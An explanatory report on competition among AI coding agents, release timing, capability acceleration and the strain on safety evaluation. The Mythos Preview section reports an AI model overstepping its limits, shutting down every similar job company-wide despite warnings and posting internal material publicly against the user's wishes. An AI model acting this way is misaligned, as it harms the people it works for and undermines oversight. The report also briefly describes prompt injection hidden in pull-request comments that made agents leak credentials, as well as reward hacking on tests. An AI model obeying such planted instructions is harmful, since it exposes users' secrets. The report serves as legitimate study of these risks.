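# Competition in AI coding tools and the pace of capability change: can safety evaluation keep up?

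## What are coding agents, and what does a safety evaluation test?

A coding agent is software that uses an AI model to read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human direction. A programmer describes a bug or a new feature in ordinary language, and the agent works on it for minutes, hours or, with the newest models, days. Coding agents are sold by frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whose models are among the most capable, and by smaller firms that began by making tools for programmers. Before a frontier lab releases a new model, it usually runs safety evaluations, which test what dangerous things the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Some of these tests finish within a day, but others need human experts and take far longer, while new models appear on the market every few weeks.

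### One task, step by step

A coding agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives Claude Code as an example of a harness and Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model that runs inside it.

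*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness and the model take turns in OpenAI's agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness then runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one, so the harness has to condense the history before it exceeds what the model can take in.

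The AI Engineer's *AI Coding Tools*, a newsletter survey from mid-2026, describes how an agent fixes a program that garbles exported data whenever a field contains a comma. The harness copies the repository (the project's code and its history) into a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. The model requests a search of the code, and the harness returns the lines that handle exports. The model then makes a plan, which in Codex it can record with a planning tool. It requests a new test that fails because of the bug, then an edit that puts quotation marks around each field, then a run of all the project's tests. The harness carries out each request, and two unrelated tests fail. With those failures now in its prompt, the model reverts half of the edit and requests another run, and it keeps revising and testing until every test passes. Finally, the agent opens a pull request,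 a proposal to merge the change into the project, and a human reviews it.

Nothing on the computer changes until the harness runs a tool, so companies put many of their controls at that step. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists the checks that a simple harness makes before it acts: whether the tool exists, the request is well formed, the file lies inside the project, and the user has to approve. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, and an "auto" mode, in which a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode. Earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans, so an ordinary software update changed how often a person approves the agent's actions.

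The harness also affects ability. The UT Austin slides report an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, rewrote the harness but kept the model fixed. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest gain came from requiring the agent to run a check on its work, where before it had only reread its code and stopped. The total gain of 13.7 points is large, but it is one company's result on one benchmark.

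### From code completion to agents

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI introduced in 2021, only suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. Editors such as Anysphere's Cursor then built models into the programmer's whole workspace, where the models could answer questions about a project and change several files at once.

Coding tools moved to agents in 2024 with Cognition's Devin. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025, Devin raised the best score on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports, from 1.96% to 13.86%. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI responded with Codex, and Google released an editor, Antigravity, that November. That same month, a Claude model became the first to score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test.

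During 2026 the products began to let users supervise many agents at once. The AI Engineer records that OpenAI put Codex into a desktop app for supervising parallel tasks in February, Cursor rebuilt its editor around a window of agents in April, and Claude Code became able to run hundreds of subordinate agents towards one goal in May. The main products of late 2026 include these three, Antigravity, Devin and Copilot, which now offers agents from several labs under one subscription. SpaceXAI's Grok Build and DeepSeek's DeepSeek Harness have joined them, and both companies published the code, according to rickhigh's *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*. Anysphere and Cognition have started to train their own models, so they are now also developers (companies that train AI models).

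Agents can now take on correspondingly larger tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, from November 2026, describes a model that works for days on loosely specified engineering problems and can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

### Why coding skill matters for safety

The skill that lets a model find and repair faults in a program also lets it find faults to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the developer's tests of the model at release, describes an example. Without human help, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public largely for that reason.

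Later versions improved at coding and cybersecurity at the same time. Anthropic now offers its strongest model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Between version 5.1 in September 2026 and version 5.2 in November, Fable's score on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, and Mythos's score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 61.7% to 76.3%. We can't conclude from these figures that coding practice itself makes a model better at hacking, because a general improvement in the model would also raise both scores. The cause makes little difference to a safety evaluator, since customers who buy the model for its better coding also get its better hacking ability.

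The other concern is AI research. Building a model is largely a matter of writing code and running experiments, and an agent that does this well can help developers build the next model sooner. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, lists automated AI research, cyberattack and biological weapons as the dangers that developers' safety policies most often cover. Anthropic set its threshold for AI research at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

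### Three kinds of safety evaluation

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure the most harm a model could do, alone or by helping someone. Testers therefore try to get the model's best performance by supplying tools and a good harness, refining the prompts, and often using a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. For coding, the typical test is to write exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes several of these tests, among them ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, on almost all the cybersecurity tests.

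Behavioural evaluations test what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Capability alone doesn't determine this, since a capable model may never misuse its abilities and a weaker one may be reckless. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the November 2026 system card, which has a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. Programmers download shared code from these online collections, so one bad upload can reach many people's computers.

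The third kind of evaluation tests safeguards, which are the filters, refusals and permission checks meant to prevent misuse of a model's abilities. Coding agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Security researchers have hidden such instructions in comments on pull requests and made agents from several companies leak passwords and other credentials. Anthropic tests its models against these attacks in coding, web browsing and general computer use. A good result on one kind of safeguard does not guarantee a good result on another, because a model that resists a stranger's hidden instructions may still help a paying user carry out an attack.

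Developers run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of version 5.1 in-house. Organisations outside the developer, called third-party evaluators, run some of the rest. These include METR. Government bodies also run some, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5.2. Both groups depend on the developer for access to a model that is not yet on sale.

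How a developer responds to a test result depends on its safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and nine set out when or how often to test. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level in hacking until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Magic, a developer of coding models and one of the twelve, named cyberattack and AI research among its main concerns and committed to developing detailed tests for them before it deployed a frontier coding model.

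### One model's path from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic documented its own mistakes along the way. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points (Anthropic calls them snapshots). Developers start using and testing some of them while training continues.

Anthropic's staff could previously use a new checkpoint in their own work as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable that the company, for the first time, kept it out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours. A team used that time to run about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found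 no sign of coherent hostile goals, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

The worst behaviour appeared after that. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early checkpoints. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job on a shared server, and it shut down every similar job running in the company, despite explicit warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour limit had led its testers to focus on the most blatant failures. More time would have helped them catch rare behaviour, which shows up only in a very large number of sessions. It would have done little about another problem, which was that the automated tests could not convincingly imitate the long working sessions in which such incidents happen.

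Anthropic then adjusted the training several times in response, so the model kept changing during the evaluation. Automated tests can keep up because a developer can repeat them on each new checkpoint, but tests with people are slower. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had experts probe the model and ran trials of whether it helped people plan dangerous work, all on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released. It used the automated scores to argue that the two checkpoints had comparable abilities. This argument is reasonable, but it means that applying the slower, richer tests to the released model depends on the automated ones. Outside testers, including government organisations, had to work within an access window, the time an evaluator has with a model before its release.

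The system card came out on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had discovered oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. Only a limited group of partners got access, for defensive security work. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the speed of this release with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The system card for version 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks after that, on 9 November.

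The harness can also change between those dates. Anthropic's behavioural tests of Mythos Preview mostly covered the underlying model in various harnesses and did not focus on Claude Code, so a harness improvement like the one LangChain measured could reach customers after testing had ended. A test result describes a particular checkpoint in a particular harness. If capabilities change faster than they can be tested, the developer can argue that the old result still applies, as Anthropic did with its weapons trials, test less, or delay release while its competitors go ahead.

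## Why do developers compete so hard over coding tools?

Coding tools bring in billions of dollars a year, and many of their customers can change supplier in minutes, so a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing substantial revenue. Code is also unusually good material for training the next model, so a company that wins programmers now improves its chances of leading later.

### Large revenue from customers who can leave

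Some of the clearest figures concern Cursor, because its new owner has to publish its results. SpaceX finished buying Anysphere, Cursor's developer, on 14 August 2026. By 30 September, Cursor had added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). That is about $4.6 billion a year. The deal valued the company at $60 billion, roughly thirteen times that rate, so SpaceX either expects much more growth or wants Cursor for more than its current income. SpaceX also granted $23.4 billion in share awards tied to employees' future work, which gives Cursor's engineers a strong reason to stay.

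Coding also changed the ranking of the frontier labs. By spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, after its coding tool went viral, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Anthropic had aimed for $30 billion in annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, and reached that eight months early. The total covers everything Anthropic sells, so it doesn't show how much came from coding. OpenAI, which had recently missed its own targets for revenue and users, then released GPT-5.5 and quickly narrowed the gap between its Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

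Such reversals can happen because customers stay uncommitted. Business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so they can switch when the ranking changes. Individual programmers can switch even faster, since Cursor offers models from several labs in one menu. The terminal version of Grok Build can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue old Claude Code and Codex sessions, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. Large organisations switch more slowly because many have to approve a model before their staff may use it.

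### Work that a computer can grade

Coding suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The developer has to check a very large number of attempts, so each check must be quick and inexpensive. A computer can often run a program's tests in seconds, and the program either passes or fails. An essay or a piece of legal advice needs a human judge, who is slow, or another model, which may judge badly.

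*Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5, a model of its own that it released in May 2026, on artificial tasks in which the model had to reimplement a feature and was rewarded based on tests. A developer can make such tasks in bulk from existing software by removing a working feature, asking the model to rebuild it, and running the tests that the original passed. Code that passes tests can still be bad, and a model can learn to pass a test in a way that nobody wanted. Even so, spending on training improves models more predictably in coding than in work that only people can grade.

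Developers get more training data when they sell the coding tool itself. The tool can record what the user asked for, what the agent tried, and whether the user kept the result. The developer can train on these records where its terms allow it, as Cursor does with its own models. A lab that sells its model through another company's tool may see the requests and replies without learning whether the programmer accepted the edit.

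Developers also use the agents on their own products. SpaceX said that a small team working with many Grok Build agents rewrote part of Grok Build in weeks, a job it had expected to take months.

### When the supplier is also a rival

Cursor built its business by reselling access to other companies' models. Programmers paid it for an editor, and it paid OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs for the models that handled their requests. Once Anthropic had Claude Code and OpenAI had Codex, Cursor was buying models from companies that were competing for its customers. The labs could supply their own agents at the cost of running the model, while Cursor had to pay the price they set, and they could also refuse to sell to it.

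Anthropic did something similar in 2025. When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another coding editor, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, but other toolmakers had learned that they could lose access to a leading model because of a change of owner, or even the prospect of one.

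Cursor had begun to train its own models, but it needed far more computing power to match the labs. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI business that SpaceX gained when it combined with Elon Musk's xAI in February. SpaceX had plenty of computing power but no leading coding product. In June the two companies agreed that SpaceX would buy Cursor outright. Fortune (2026) described the aim as building a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

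SpaceX and Cursor's first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. Cursor (2026) told its customers that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run.

Cursor went on selling its rivals' models throughout. In July it added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and recommended the largest version, Sol, for difficult coding problems. But it now had a reason to steer users towards its own models. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, shows that Cursor's plans that month included a pool of usage for Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and its automatic model selector. Cursor also ran a promotion suggesting Grok 4.5 for new chats. ZakThompsonEchelon, in *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, complained that the editor kept switching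 on Grok regardless of the user's choice. Cursor's staff replied that a bug had let the promotion override users' settings, even where an organisation had not approved the model, and they withdrew the promotion.

On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the platform, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor left only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI also cited a new level of accountability for the use of Astra, its forthcoming model.

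The underlying issue in the dispute was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. IDC says Musk acknowledged that xAI used OpenAI outputs to train Grok. Cursor can collect OpenAI's answers in bulk from debugging, code review and long programming tasks, and those answers could help SpaceX improve Grok. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

Anthropic did the opposite. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, an Anthropic co-founder said the company planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, as Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor more generously than Windsurf because it values access to SpaceX's computers. This is plausible because Anthropic and SpaceX have a partnership, but IDC has no direct evidence of Anthropic's reasons.

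Losing OpenAI's models might not have hurt Cursor much. Michael Truell, its co-founder, said they accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. But Truell had an interest in playing down the damage, and share of traffic is weak evidence of how many customers would leave over a missing model.

The cut-off never took place. On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor. Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) that the editor now carries the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical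 progress by both teams made it possible.

OpenAI's stated motive was to enforce its terms. IDC inferred that it also had a commercial motive, because programmers who wanted OpenAI's strongest models would move to Codex. The December agreement fits the stated motive better, since a company trying to weaken a rival tool would be unlikely to supply it with Astra. The agreement would also fit a third explanation, that OpenAI used the deadline to bargain for a better deal.

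### Competition between pairs of model and harness

A programmer who pays for a coding agent gets both a model and a harness, and each affects how well the other works. LangChain's rewritten harness gave some idea of how large that effect can be. A developer that controls both can train the model with the harness's own tools, so that it learns how to request a search or format an edit in that system. Its engineers can then adjust the harness to suit the model, for example by adding a check where the model tends to stop too early.

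IDC expects the main contest to be between pairs of models and harnesses: GPT models in Codex, Claude in Claude Code, and Grok in Cursor's harness. SpaceX has moved in this direction by keeping the harness that made Cursor popular, as Bonifacic notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and the older Grok Build terminal program now runs on it too.

Because a coding tool pairs a model with a harness, a lab with the best model can lose customers to a slightly weaker model in a better harness, and a toolmaker with the best harness can lose its supply of models. Labs have responded by building tools, and toolmakers by training models. A company that owns both can also set a single price for them, or include generous use of its own model in a subscription, which a reseller would struggle to match.

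There is still a case for keeping them separate. A tool with many models lets a programmer use a cheap one for small edits and an expensive one for a hard bug. Truell says the company is still committed to model choice, though Ehsan points out that developers who liked Cursor's neutrality may read the Grok name as a sign of lock-in. IDC thinks Grok 4.6 is underrated and reports "meaningful adoption" among Cursor's users, but gives no numbers. Some of that use may come from Cursor's promotion of its own models.

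A test result holds only for one model in one harness, so each new pairing gives safety evaluators more to test. Astra needs separate tests in Codex and in Grok Build, and a different company updates each product.

### Price and open-weight models

Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, with separate prices for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. SpaceXAI competed on price from the start with Grok 4.5. Musk described it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the company conceded that it did not beat its rivals' largest and latest models. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* compares its price with those of OpenAI's new models. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by 80%,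 according to the Serbian edition of its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026).

| Model, July 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |

These differences add up because an agent rereads a growing prompt at every step. At these prices, ignoring discounts for repeated text, a task that takes two million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $13.00 with Sol, $12.50 with Opus 4.8, $4.60 with Grok 4.5, and 52 cents with Luna after the cut. A weaker model may need more attempts, so the real gap is often smaller, but it is still wide enough to make a business with thousands of daily tasks try the cheaper model first.

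Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down further. Several hosting companies can offer the same model, and since none of them owns it, they compete on speed and on prices close to the cost of running it. A lab then can't charge much more for tasks the free model does well enough. It can cut the price of its own small models, and it can also try to stay ahead on the hardest tasks, where customers still pay more. That lead lasts only until an open-weight model catches up, so labs have a reason to release better models often.

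Toolmakers also gain from open-weight models, because no supplier can withdraw them. Grok Build's terminal version offers open models alongside those from Anthropic and Google. It is unclear whether open models had anything to do with Luna's price cut. OpenAI may have been responding to Grok 4.5, or it may have found a cheaper way to run Luna.

### Releases timed against rivals

Rival developers often release models close together. Four released frontier models within 25 days in late 2025: xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 the next day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. In July, Grok 4.5 came out one day before GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which became available on the same Thursday, according to Platformer's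 *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

Shared launch dates do not by themselves show that the companies were racing each other to the day, because some would occur by chance. If five developers each released five models a year on randomly chosen weekdays, any two of them would share a launch date about once in ten years. Five developers make ten pairs, so chance alone would produce about one shared date a year. A gap of minutes, as in February, is much harder to put down to chance. Even then, neither company could have trained a model in response to the other's announcement. At short notice, either could at most have moved the launch of a model that was already finished or nearly so.

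Government clearance may also explain the July cluster. Platformer observed that the main question about new models had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use them. OpenAI had needed clearance for the wider release of GPT-5.6, so its launch date depended at least partly on the government.

Grok 4.5 offers better evidence of motive because an internal memo about its launch reached the press. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memo compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Earlier that week, SpaceXAI and Cursor had postponed the launch by a few days to make the model faster and more efficient, so that it could compete with those two in some respects.

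## How fast are capabilities changing, and do coding agents speed it up?

Launch dates are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. In July 2026, the month of Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6, developers released twelve models that the research group Epoch AI has since scored on its general index of capability. None of them beat Claude Fable 5, released in June, so the index's top score did not change in July.

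"AI is speeding up" can mean that developers release more models, that the lead changes more often, or that the best model improves faster. Each causes a different problem for safety evaluators. More releases mean more tests to run, even when a model is barely better than the last one. Frequent changes of lead give a developer less time to profit from being ahead, which makes a delay for testing more expensive. When the best model improves faster, dangerous abilities arrive sooner, so the tests for them have to be ready sooner.

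### How more releases can look like faster progress

Imagine a developer whose best internal model starts at 100 points on some test and gains one point every month. For the first year, the developer releases its latest model every six months. A rival then enters the market, and the developer switches to monthly releases.

| Year | Releases | Gain of the internal model | Best model on sale at year's end | Gain that customers see |
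|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 points | 106 | 12 points |
| 2 | 12 | 12 points | 123 | 17 points |
| 3 | 12 | 12 points | 135 | 12 points |

At the end of the first year, the model on sale is six months behind the internal one. A year later, it is only one month behind. Customers therefore see a gain of 17 points in the second year, about 40% more than the 12 they saw in the first, even though research moved at the same pace throughout. The five extra points come from the shorter delay, which can't shrink by another five months, so the gain falls back to 12 in the third year. A chart of the first two years alone would seem to show acceleration.

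Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this effect in one version of its data by joining each record-holding model to the next with a straight line. In the example, that line would rise by one point a month in every year.

### Seventeen changes of lead

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted 48 days.

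OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes in the lead, so the lead passed between companies only nine times, roughly once a quarter. Some of the changes may also be noise. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but the index's margin of error is usually several points wide. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points in one of Epoch's datasets and trails it by 0.29 in another.

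The lead can also change often while capability rises slowly. It changed four times between late February and late June 2024, but the best score rose by less than four points. In the six and a half months after OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the lead changed only twice and the best score rose by eight points. o1-mini and o1-preview were the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since they appeared, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model.

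### Three of four measures show a speed-up

In its April 2026 study, Epoch tested whether this was a real change of pace. It used four measures of capability: its own index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that an agent completes half the time), an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing working code under tight limits. It fitted eight curves to the history of each measure. They ranged from a straight line, the slowest, which means constant progress, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a particular date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for all other models.

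A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier data, checked its predictions against the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the alternatives predicted better than the single straight line. The pair of lines did best overall. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved once to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating.

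Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML. It suggests this may be because the test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, whereas recent training has concentrated on agents that can use tools and keep trying. That explanation fits the way developers train coding agents. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

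The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Those are also the subjects with benchmarks that have run long enough for Epoch to study, so we can't tell whether models have improved as quickly at work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a research question or judging whether a design will be easy to maintain. A computer can often check whether a hacking attempt worked, so planning for the faster trend is the more cautious choice for safety evaluators.

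### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it hires skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the time the task takes a person, t. In simplified form:

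p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The parameter b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The two-hour figure describes the difficulty of the task, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every task. The people METR hires also come to each task without background knowledge, so two hours is how long a new recruit or freelancer would take. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

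Time horizons are much shorter when more reliability is required. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for a 50% success rate but only about one hour for 80%. A company that needs dependable work would care more about the 80% figure, while the 50% figure might be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. In January 2026 it repeated the estimate with more tasks and found a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second.

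Each new measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR has to set up the agent, restart broken runs, and have people check suspected cheating. METR is also running out of suitable tasks, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

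### Coding agents that help build the next model

Better coding agents could be one cause of the faster pace. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), the multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had Mythos Preview.

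More code does not necessarily mean the next model arrives sooner, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's agents are far better, but the bias may remain. In a 2026 METR survey, engineers and researchers reported that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

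In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a more direct measurement. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

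The main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which covered released and unreleased models. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At twice the old pace, the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would bring as much progress as twenty weeks did before.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR offered two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's figures are the better guide.

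METR's access was unusually deep but still limited. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's staff could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It gave competition as the reason, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones rested on hidden evidence, but outsiders have to trust those conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

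METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. METR also found no obvious shortage of computing power or data that would stop the acceleration over the following year. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

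Anthropic's safety threshold for AI research is also a doubled pace of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the doubling is measured against the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and a doubling it only expects also counts. The cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra argued from METR's report that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on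 its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, and did not claim to have observed a doubling from current ones.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half on things AI doesn't speed up, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that each project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion. If coding becomes eight times faster, a project that took one week now takes:

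0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.56 weeks

The researcher completes 1.78 times as many projects. Coding is only half the work, so even if it took no time, output could only double.

Kwa points out that if every project needs fixed proportions of code and other work, as this strict version assumes, the amount of code can't rise faster than the number of projects, so it too could at most double. But Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code. Either researchers are substituting code for other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run, or much of the extra code is of little use.

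For the first possibility, Kwa uses a standard economic model in which researchers can partly replace one kind of work with the other. If coding took half their time before AI and their code output has since grown by a factor of M, their total output grows by a factor of the square root of M, or 2.83 when M is 8. This figure stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when Kwa varies, over a wide range, how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Kwa's colleagues at METR don't all accept the model.

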